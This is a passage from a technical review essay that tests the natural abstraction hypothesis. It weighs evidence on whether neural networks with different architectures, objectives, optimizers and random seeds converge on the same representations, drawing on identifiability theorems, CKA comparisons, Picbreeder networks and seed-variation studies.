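Transformers and convolutional networks differ in which parts of an input they combine first, but both pass numbers through many layers of weighted sums. Both also usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers also kept the designs that did well on the same kinds of task. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their 162 networks are skewed towards systems suited to tasks people find useful. Agreement between the two designs makes it less likely that one particular architecture is the cause, but it is weak evidence for a claim about "a wide variety" of learners.

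Brains are a more demanding comparison because evolution and experience, rather than engineers, shaped them. Mahner and colleagues found that the more widely shared a network's dimensions were, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects (a correlation of 0.74). Networks with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Within each network, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time and the other half 37%, where chance is 33%.

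The macaques are especially useful here because they had no part in taking or labelling the photographs. But people chose the objects in the test, and macaques and people have closely related visual systems. Convolutional networks aren't fully independent of brains either, because their inventors borrowed the idea of small local detectors from the visual cortex. An octopus would make a stronger comparison because its eyes and brain evolved separately from ours.

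Training networks without ordinary gradient descent would test whether another shared cause, the learning rule, explains their similarity. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained one convolutional design with four learning rules and compared the resulting networks with human brain scans. One rule was the standard method, and another adjusted connections according to when the units fired. In a brain area that responds to objects, three of the rules matched the scans better than an untrained network did, the fourth was borderline, and the four did not differ from one another. This suggests that the learning rule may not matter much, but the evidence is limited to one design and three people.

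The study's main result was that an untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a network trained in the standard way. Leutenegger has since added a notice that this result is not robust. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traced the result to a choice about how to normalize the brain data. In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network never beat the trained one under that dataset's standard normalization. Experimenters who use untrained networks as a baseline should therefore fix the normalization in advance, along with the rest of the measure.

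A test of the hypothesis could also include learners without layers, such as a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and two inputs count as neighbors if they often end up in the same final group. One could train such trees, a transformer and a convolutional network to predict one region of a gas from another, and check that they predict equally well. If all three then grouped states of the gas by temperature more strongly than their untrained versions or the raw measurements did, shared architecture would be a poor explanation for the similarity.

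## Ruling out shared objectives and optimizer biases

Networks with different architectures and training data can still agree because developers train them in similar ways, often with the same objective and almost always with some version of gradient descent. In some theorems, a shared objective or optimizer is enough to make networks agree, whether or not the world abstracts well.

### What a shared objective guarantees

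A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it completely. The weights of a neural network aren't identifiable, because two units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any output. But *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that for a large family of networks, the data do determine the representation up to a linear transformation.

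The family includes image classifiers and language models like GPT-2. Such a network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), in its last hidden layer, and has another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible answer y. The probability it gives to an answer is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If y₀ is any fixed answer, then

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so each answer y supplies one linear equation connecting f(x) to f′(x). If the network has M answers whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, we can solve these equations to get f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

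The diversity condition requires independent directions for both answers and inputs. GPT-2 meets it easily because it has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer units in its last layer. A network that only predicts whether a gas will burst its box doesn't meet it, because its two possible answers supply one equation, which fixes one number, the log-odds of bursting. Anything else in its last layer could differ from network to network.

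The proof doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from. If a programmer gave every photograph its own random probabilities over 1,000 labels, two networks that reproduced them exactly and met the diversity condition would still have linearly equivalent representations, even though there would be nothing to abstract. Linear equivalence between networks that share both data and objective is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis.

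Networks can also agree with each other without matching the world. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call a representation statistically identifiable if every run that reaches the optimum produces it, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the variables that generated the data. *Position* (2025) makes much the same distinction between relative and absolute identifiability. Structural identifiability requires assumptions about how those variables produce the data, and experimenters can rarely check these assumptions.

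Nelson and colleagues extended the statistical results to earlier layers. If the rest of the network roughly preserves distances, an earlier layer is the same from run to run up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error that grows with the distortion. They then removed most of the remaining freedom with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions in the data. For a gear, this could separate rotation from temperature. But that wouldn't support claim 1b, that learners use a discrete set of abstractions, because the separation would come from the experimenter's method.

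Real networks only get close to the optimum, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this isn't enough to guarantee similar representations. One classifier might place its inputs in clusters, one for each label, with cats next to dogs and far from trucks, while another has the same clusters in a different order, with cats next to trucks. Both can give the correct label a probability as close to 1 as we like if the vectors g(y) are long enough, yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found substantial differences of this kind between classifiers that performed about equally well.

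The two classifiers rank the wrong answers differently, such as whether a picture of a cat is more likely to be a dog or a truck. The probabilities of those answers are so small that they hardly affect the usual training score. Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that networks close by this measure must have similar representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

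This result slightly supports the hypothesis. If a shared objective doesn't force nearly optimal networks to agree, the agreement we observe has some further cause, which could be the optimizer or structure in the data.

### Training on different tasks

The most direct control is to give the learners different objectives in the same world. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with a map of 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random identification number, and the networks never receive its coordinates. They learn only from questions and answers about numbered cities, such as how far apart two of them are. There are seven tasks:

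- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the region that a group of others encloses
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. The cities formed long threads when the task was distances, a two-dimensional sheet for angles, separate fragments for compass directions, and a diffuse cloud for enclosure. The distance networks were especially unlike the others by CKA. No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task.

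Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared pairs with no task in common. These networks were much more alike than the single-task networks, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 of six. Chance can't explain a score that high, because the noise formula d/(n + d) gives only about 0.05 for about 4,500 cities with 256 numbers each.

The networks that failed to learn the crossing task also serve as a rough control for architecture. They had the same design and processed the same city numbers as the other single-task networks, but their CKA with those networks was near zero. So the architecture doesn't produce this agreement without successful learning.

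These results fit the condition Wentworth placed on the hypothesis in reply to Harwood, that learners with different goals should converge if those goals reward fairly general capabilities. They also fit a suggestion by Huh and colleagues that fewer representations will work for many tasks than for a few. In the city world, for example, stretching the whole map from east to west wouldn't change which cities lie inside which regions, so the enclosure task gives a network no reason to keep the map's proportions. Stretching the map would change distances, though, so fewer representations will work for a network that learns both tasks.

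Two or three geometry tasks are still far from general capability. Every task is also a function of the same two coordinates, so the experimenter chose a world with a compact summary and tested only that summary. A harder test would be to include many other facts about the cities, such as climate and language, and check whether networks trained on different tasks still learn the same few summaries.

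The networks converged mostly in how they arranged the information. A linear map could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from networks trained on any single task except crossing, so those networks already shared the information, which is all the natural latent theorem guarantees. The extra agreement in geometry needs another explanation, which might be the optimizer, since every network used the same one.

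All the networks also had the same transformer design and learned by predicting the next character. Park acknowledges that a full test would need different architectures. A smaller concern is that networks with more tasks also had more varied data. Every network processed 42 million rows in total, but each task had its own million distinct rows. Training a single-task network on two or three million distinct rows would show whether the extra variety matters.

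Another experiment suggests that a shared representation may not guide later learning. Park trained a network on all seven tasks, then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic and taught the network about them through selected tasks. When those tasks included distance, the network did worse than expected on the new cities in other tasks. A linear map fitted to the old cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when the selected tasks left distance out. The network had apparently stored the new cities outside its existing representation of the old ones. Experimenters testing whether a learner uses an abstraction should therefore also check whether it applies that abstraction to new cases.

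### How an optimizer can align networks

A theorem about gradient descent shows that the optimizer can produce perfect agreement. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another and do nothing else. Theirs are embedded, with a frozen matrix at each end that stands for the rest of a larger network:

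f(x) = M_out · W_D ⋯ W₂ · W₁ · M_in · x

Training adjusts only W₁ to W_D. The correct outputs are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise unrelated to x. Two such networks may differ in width, depth and frozen matrices. They may also receive the inputs in different forms, Z_A x and Z_B x, much as a photograph and a caption present one scene differently.

Two layers are aligned, with a linear CKA of 1, if the inner products between their representations of the inputs are the same up to a constant factor. According to the theorem, every hidden layer of one network is aligned with every hidden layer of the other if both networks are wide enough to represent V and reach the solution that stochastic gradient descent is biased toward.

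This is surprising because there are infinitely many best solutions, and almost none of them are aligned with a given other network. As in the two-layer example, replacing W₂ with W₂T and W₁ with T⁻¹W₁, for any invertible matrix T, leaves every output the same. But the inner product between two hidden representations h and h′ changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀ(T⁻¹)ᵀT⁻¹h′. These match for all inputs only if T is a rotation or reflection, and a matrix chosen at random almost never is.

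#### The hidden penalty

Something other than accuracy must choose among these solutions, and in this theorem it is a side effect of taking steps of finite size. Let L be the average loss, which training tries to reduce, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. One step of gradient descent takes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L. A path that adjusted its direction continuously would, over the same time, arrive at approximately

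θ − η∇L + (η²/2) · H∇L

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The discrete step lacks the last term. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², leaving that term out has nearly the same effect as following a continuous path down a slightly different loss:

L + (η/4) · ‖∇L‖²

When each training step uses the whole dataset, this penalty is the same for all the lowest-loss solutions, because ∇L is zero at each of them. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time, and the penalty then becomes, on average, (η/4) · E‖∇ℓ‖², where ℓ is the loss on a single example and E is the average over examples. Noise in the examples makes their individual gradients nonzero even at a lowest-loss solution, and the size of these gradients differs between solutions. Ziyin and Chuang consider the limit of a very small learning rate, where training finds the lowest-loss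 solution with the smallest penalty.

#### Why the penalty selects aligned solutions

Two layers without frozen matrices are enough to show the mechanism. Let z be the input in the form the network receives it, h = W₁z the hidden representation and r the remaining error, which at the best solution is just noise. Differentiating the squared error gives

E‖∇ℓ‖² = 4 · ( E‖W₂ᵀr‖² · E‖z‖² + E‖r‖² · E‖h‖² )

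The first term grows with the outgoing weights W₂, and the second with the hidden activity h. Accuracy fixes the product W₂W₁, so shrinking one term enlarges the other, and the penalty is lowest at a particular balance between them.

Suppose the inputs are a gear's rotation and temperature, each with variance 1 and unrelated to the other, and the network has to output 4 times the rotation and 1 times the temperature, with equal noise in both. If the hidden layer stores them at scales a₁ and a₂, the outgoing weights must be 4/a₁ and 1/a₂, and the penalty is proportional to

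a₁² + a₂² + 16/a₁² + 1/a₂²

The penalty is 19 at scales of 4 and 1, and also at scales of 1 and 1. Its minimum is 10, at scales of 2 and 1. Mixing the two quantities in the hidden layer doesn't lower the penalty below 10, and rotating the whole representation leaves it unchanged. Every network that minimizes the penalty therefore stores rotation at twice the scale of temperature, up to a rotation of the representation.

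If a second network receives the temperature in units that make the readings ten times as large, only E‖z‖² changes in the formula, rising from 2 to 101. The best scales for rotation and temperature both increase by the same factor, which doesn't affect alignment. The network's first layer has undone the change of units. Ziyin and Chuang apply the same kind of balance to every pair of neighboring layers and find that the result doesn't depend on the frozen matrices or the form of the input.

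#### Agreement about anything

The matrix V can be any matrix. If it is a square matrix of random numbers, the outputs generally depend on every part of the input, and no shorter summary of the input is enough to compute them. The networks still align perfectly. Within the theorem's assumptions, alignment is therefore certain whether or not the world abstracts well. The likelihood ratio is 1, so observing alignment should not change belief in the hypothesis.

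Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result, and a footnote adds a seventh, the last in this table.

| Change | Why perfect alignment fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step | It penalizes the weights instead of the activity, so the form of the inputs matters again. |
| Gradient flow, the limit of continuous training on the average loss | The difference between W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ never changes, so the result depends on the initial weights. |
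| Different transformations of the correct outputs | The best balance between layers depends on the outputs. No experiment had yet confirmed this prediction. |
| Stopping at a saddle point or a local minimum | At a saddle point, for example, the network has learned only part of V. |
| Input features that only one network receives | The representations differ if the correct outputs depend on those features. |
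| The edge of stability, a limit on how steeply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable | The aligned solution may lie where the curvature is too great for training to settle. |
| Errors that depend on the input | The proof requires the remaining error to be unrelated to the input. |

The gear example shows how much weight decay can matter. If weight decay alone determined the solution, the network with ordinary units would again store rotation and temperature at scales of 2 and 1. The network with larger temperature readings would store them at 2 and about 3.2, because a small weight would produce a large temperature signal. CKA between the two networks would be only 0.59.

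The theorem is better evidence that an optimizer can align networks than that it does so in practice, because developers commonly use weight decay and errors in nonlinear networks usually depend on the input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the gradient penalty as apparently weaker than another side effect of training, a bias toward regions where the loss curves gently. The theorem can't explain Park's result, because Park's networks had different correct outputs and were trained with weight decay.

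To test whether the aligning penalty explains why networks agree, an experimenter could train some pairs of networks on small batches without weight decay, and others on the whole dataset in very small steps, until all were equally accurate. The second procedure nearly removes the penalty that is present in the first. If the networks in both kinds of pair agreed equally well, the penalty would be a poor explanation for their agreement. The experimenter could also repeat the comparison with random targets, where any agreement must come from something other than a good summary.

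### The same picture from a different search

A much larger change in training method can remove agreement between two networks even when they have the same architecture and output. The best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that computes a pixel's color from its position. A visitor chose parents from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm altered their networks to produce the next 15. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and over many generations they found butterflies, apples and a skull.

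In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues gave a copy of the skull network's architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Because the only input is a position, the activity of each hidden unit is also a picture, so anyone can compare how the networks build up the image.

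The evolved network has left-right symmetry from its early layers onward, and separate units for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network seems to have no symmetric pattern until its output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, such changes only distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

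A different choice of coordinates could make the trained network look more orderly. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the directions in which activity varied most and by changing weights in random directions, but the difference remained.

This seems to count against the hypothesis. The pattern common to both halves of the skull is, at least loosely, what a natural latent should be. It can be inferred from either half, and once it is known, one half provides little more information about the other. Yet only one of the two networks uses it. The identifiability theorems don't help, since three color values per pixel put few constraints on the hidden layers.

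A defender can reply that drawing one picture is about as narrow as a task can be. The trained network had enough capacity to draw each side separately, and using symmetry would have brought no benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, eight and so on, to see whether it eventually uses symmetry, but they did not run the experiment. The hypothesis predicts that it will, at least once separate rules for each skull take up too much of the network's capacity. If the network drew thousands of skulls well and still handled the two sides separately, that would count against the hypothesis.

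The evolved network isn't clean evidence for natural abstractions either, because people selected its ancestors. People tend to like symmetry, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything resembling a skull. Human taste may have introduced the abstraction, just as it influences which photographs people take.

The fractures may depend more on optimizing directly for one target than on the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce its images as fixed targets, without people guiding it. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

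A network's wiring also affects the features it learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections of an evolved network, randomized its trainable weights, and retrained it by gradient descent, and some symmetric features appeared. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left much more regular features.

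To measure this, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Their pruning method scored above zero on all three pictures tested, while three standard methods scored zero when pruning to the same size. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks. The measure is rough because it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture. But the results suggest that gradient descent can find unified representations when the architecture makes them easy to reach.

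Gradient descent can also find regular representations when training rewards regularity directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the main network's activity through a very narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. They penalized the main network for activity that was hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, networks trained by gradient descent to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had much more symmetric hidden units, though not with every random seed.

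Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. On such problems, a network often fits its training examples early but gets new ones right only much later, a delay called grokking. With weight decay alone, half the runs had reached 99% accuracy on new problems by 98,000 steps. With the most effective version of the compression penalty, half had reached it by 8,000 steps. Here, a pressure for regular representations also led to correct answers sooner, as we would expect if simple representations reflect real structure in the problem.

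### Simplicity as confound or mechanism

Huh and colleagues proposed that a shared preference for simple solutions is one cause of convergence, and there is evidence that deep networks have this preference. A sceptic counts it as a confound, since networks may agree only because they prefer the same kinds of function.

Proponents regard this same preference for simplicity as the mechanism that leads learners to natural abstractions. On Wentworth's account, predicting the world correctly takes far fewer resources with natural abstractions than without them, so learners with limited resources should end up using them. If so, an experimenter who removed all pressure for simplicity would also remove the cause being tested. The trained skull network may show what happens when there is too little of that pressure.

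"Simple" can mean that a solution has small weights, few active units, a short description or a smooth output, and these properties can favor different representations. Ziyin and Chuang say that simplicity doesn't explain their theorem, because all the competing solutions compute the same function. But the winning solution has the smallest combination of hidden activity and outgoing weights, which is another kind of simplicity. This preference produces agreement even when the targets are random, so the sceptic is right in that setting.

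Simplicity may also fail to determine a single answer. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a V-shaped curve, y = |x|, that a learner observes only between −1 and 1. A single V that continues upward forever and a repeating zigzag fit the data equally well, and both are regular and use one rule for the left and right sides. Lehman and Stanley think the same training data nearly always has several equally plausible unified representations. Two learners that both choose the V might share a bias, and only data from outside the interval could show whether the V is correct.

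The disputed question is therefore whether a preference for simplicity leads to agreement only where the world has a good summary. An experimenter can test this by varying the kind of simplicity pressure and the structure of the world separately.

Suppose two artificial worlds each have a left and a right region, with 100 sensors in each region. Networks have to predict the readings on the right from those on the left.

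In the *temperature world*, every reading is a common temperature plus independent noise, both with variance 1. The temperature is very nearly a natural latent, because averaging the readings in either region gives it to within about a tenth of its standard deviation, and the regions are independent once it is known.

In the *paired world*, each sensor on the left has a correlation of about 0.2 with one partner on the right and is unrelated to all the others. With bell-shaped distributions, the two regions share about 2.8 bits of information in total in both worlds. But in the paired world, no quantity calculated from one region correlates above about 0.2 with any quantity calculated from the other, so there is no natural latent.

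The experimenter then trains pairs of networks in each world. In some pairs, both networks have the same pressure for simplicity, such as weight decay. In others, one network has weight decay and the other has a narrow middle layer.

| World | Same pressure | Different pressures, if simplicity is only a confound | Different pressures, if simplicity leads to natural abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
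| Temperature | Networks agree | Agreement falls | Agreement stays high, and the networks encode temperature |
| Paired | Networks may agree | Agreement falls | Agreement falls |

For linear networks, we can calculate the result without training them. In the paired world, two networks with 100 hidden units and weak weight decay would have a CKA of 1, even though there is no summary to find. If one had only ten hidden units, it could keep any ten of the hundred independent signals equally well, and CKA would drop to about 0.32. In the temperature world, CKA would be 1 in both cases, because each network needs only one number.

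That result favors the proponent, but it is nearly guaranteed in a world with only one thing to learn. A fairer experiment would use nonlinear networks and a simulation of many interacting particles, where several summaries predict fairly well and the programmer has written none of them in. For comparison, the experimenter could scramble the interactions so that the regions share as much information as before but have no compact summary.

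The penalty of Sheppard and colleagues would be useful here because an experimenter can increase it gradually. If natural abstractions are correct and also incur little penalty, strengthening the penalty should increase agreement in the original simulation with little loss of accuracy, and should reduce accuracy much more in the scrambled one. If agreement rose just as much in both, the shared bias would be the better explanation. The experimenter should also test the networks on particle densities and speeds outside the training range, where two summaries that fit the training data equally well, like the V and the zigzag, would give different predictions.

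## Retraining networks: how much varies from run to run

To interpret a difference between two networks, we need to know how much networks differ when only the random seed changes. Suppose a transformer and a convolutional network have a CKA of 0.60. If two transformers trained from different seeds have a CKA of 0.62, changing the architecture made little difference, but if they have a CKA of 0.95, it made a large one.

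As the first section noted, agreement between repeated runs is only weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Disagreement is more informative, because a defender can't blame it on a difference in data, architecture, objective, optimizer or capacity. A defender can still argue that both networks may be too small to learn everything. How much the disagreement counts against the hypothesis depends on what varies between runs.

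### Four kinds of variation

Imagine retraining a network that predicts how a gear will behave. The new run could differ from the old one in four ways.

| What varies | Example | How to detect it | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinates** | Both networks encode rotation and temperature, but in different directions of their activity. | A simple map fitted on some inputs translates one network into the other on new inputs. | None for claim 1a. It matters for 1b if single features in one network are mixtures of those in the other. |
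| **Order of learning** | One network learns rotation first and the other temperature, but both end up with both. | Compare the runs at several points in training. | Little, unless training stops early or the order leaves lasting traces. |
| **Features, with the same behavior** | One network tracks the gear's speed, and the other keeps a separate record for every tooth. | The outputs match, but no simple map recovers one network's features from the other. | Direct. It counts against 1a if new runs keep adding features, and much less if they all draw on a small pool. |
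| **Behavior on new inputs** | Both networks predict well at room temperature but disagree about a hot gear. | Test the networks outside the range of their training data. | Direct, if the training data were varied enough to favor one answer. |

### Matching units across runs

*Convergent Learning*, an early study by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), mostly found differences in coordinates, meaning in what individual units respond to. It trained four copies of a convolutional network on ImageNet from different random weights, and their accuracies were almost equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. It then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it best. The share of units with no correlation above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

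In the first two layers, a weighted sum of a few units in one network could predict a unit in the other, with only a moderate loss of accuracy compared with using the whole layer. This took an average of about five units in the first layer and two or three in the second. So small groups of units seem to encode the same information in both networks even where single units don't correspond. In the deeper layers, even sums over the whole layer predicted poorly. Li, Yosinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different features or the fitting had failed.

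In language models, even fewer single units match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models and averaged these values. They then subtracted the same average for randomly rotated versions of those models' layers, and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. In a medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in a small one. Most of these responded to something recognizable, such as a particular letter or medical text.

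The other 98.7% of neurons don't necessarily encode anything specific to one run. If two models had the same features but spread each one over many neurons, few neurons would count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed it was the smallest possible change, so the result would be a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect after larger changes. That is reasonable for single neurons in models of one size. But agreement tends to grow with capacity, so two large models of different designs could agree more than two small ones with different seeds.

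*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that universal neurons appeared early in training and that over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Removing universal neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions. These neurons tend to have large weights, so the best comparison is removing other neurons with equally large weights.

Describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference inputs avoids the problem of coordinates, because those angles stay the same if a network's activity rotates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* includes experiments that use these angles to connect the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training. If the combined network works well, the two runs probably differed mainly in coordinates, at least for the information the task needs.

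### One algorithm, different features

In small enough networks, researchers can try to identify every feature. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. One group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to name the one rearrangement equivalent to doing both in turn. The researchers concluded that every network they examined used the same algorithm, which turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the rearrangement whose matrix best matches the product.

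This group has only six basic codes, or ways to assign the matrices, apart from the one that gives every rearrangement the number 1. The simplest assigns 1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces the rearrangement. The others use matrices from 4 by 4 to 6 by 6. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned the simplest code and one of the 4-by-4 codes. Some learned other codes, and the number of codes each network learned also varied. None learned the 6-by-6 code. The simplest code consistently came first, but the networks didn't learn all the codes in order of size.

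Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, meaning that they share particular features. The result is still compatible with Claim 1a of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows learners to use different subsets of one small pool, since the 50 runs used only five codes between them. But the mathematics of the group guarantees a small pool for any network that uses this algorithm, so we can't infer from the result whether networks trained on photographs or text also draw on a small pool.

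### Equal scores, different rules

Networks that score equally well on familiar inputs can behave very differently on new ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT, so this was not full retraining. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier varied.

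On familiar kinds of sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. But on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The worst copies had apparently learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the copies that failed and those that did relatively well lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights, which suggests that the two groups learned distinct solutions.

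A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the training data gave the copies too little reason to prefer grammar to word overlap. If so, more varied training sentences should make the copies behave more alike, and McCoy and colleagues suggest trying that. They also suggest a stronger inductive bias, but agreement produced that way might reflect the bias more than the world. They point out that people usually arrive at similar rules of grammar even though each child hears different sentences. The hypothesis predicts this kind of convergence, but people's similar brains could also explain it.

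Some differences between runs appear only because the test set is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another sentence task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test sentences. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7% of the variance (0.21²/0.80²). For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so real differences made up 86%.

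The subject-object scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, which a small test set can't explain. If the copies were equally good and made independent mistakes, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences.

### Language models retrained from scratch

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 full pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into training sequences. Classifiers recovered linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well from different runs, and the main phases of training came at similar times.

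The runs agreed less on answers to multiple-choice questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5. With four equally popular options, two runs would then give the same answer about 62% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models still knew very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer then.

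Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar early peak when they compared next-token probabilities across five seeds from the same collection. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly became alike, but only because they were all learning how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, and after that slowly became more alike again. Their predictions kept improving throughout, so runs can diverge even as they improve.

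Runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest never did and ended about as far apart as they had started. This fits the defender's claim that small learners disagree because they lack capacity, though even the largest models here were small by current standards. Runs with different seeds agreed best on common words and on function words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of the meaning. On rare words, where the data were thinnest, they ended up less alike than at the start.

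Runs can also reach a similar result by different routes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small language model organizes tokens during training. The maps for four seeds had much the same overall shape, including a protruding group of tokens called the spacing fin. As the fin developed, some tokens broke away from the main body of the map in two of the runs but not in the other two.

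*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the pattern of CKA scores among a model's own layers was nearly the same across three seeds. That is weak evidence of shared features, because two models with entirely different features could have the same pattern.

### Lasting traces of training history

The order of learning can have lasting effects. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

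In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When they first met this standard, their CKA averaged 0.861 over two layers, and they gave different answers on about 3% of images. With layers this narrow and 2,000 test images, chance similarity would be only about 0.03 to 0.06, so calibrating for it would change little. In a longer experiment with five pairs, CKA was still only 0.81 after 50,000 steps of shared training. The difference also appeared when the two early phases used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other.

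The networks seem to have kept nearly the same information in different arrangements. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on each network's activity, their average accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled examples per digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. This fits the natural latent theorem, which guarantees only that learners share information.

Part of the trace may come from units that became inactive and could no longer adjust. Using units that can always adjust reduced the difference in all five pairs tested, though five pairs are too few to be confident.

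The study doesn't compare these results with networks that have different starting weights but the same training history, so we can't tell whether a CKA of 0.861 is low. Changing the seed alone might produce a larger difference than reversing the order of training.

### Using seeds as the noise level

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report this kind of baseline in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language of 13 words, with ten runs for each of three objectives: predicting the next word, learning from labels to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and learning the same judgment from rewards. To compare two networks, they correlated the distances between sentences in one with those in the other.

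Runs with the same objective had average correlations between 0.70 and 0.78. Between a network that predicted words and one that learned from labels, the correlation was only about 0.08. If we treat the variation between seeds as noise, we can correct for it by dividing by the geometric mean of the two same-objective correlations:

0.081 / √(0.710 × 0.762) ≈ 0.11

So seed noise explains very little of the difference. The training objective may not explain all of it, because the word-prediction networks trained only on grammatical sentences.

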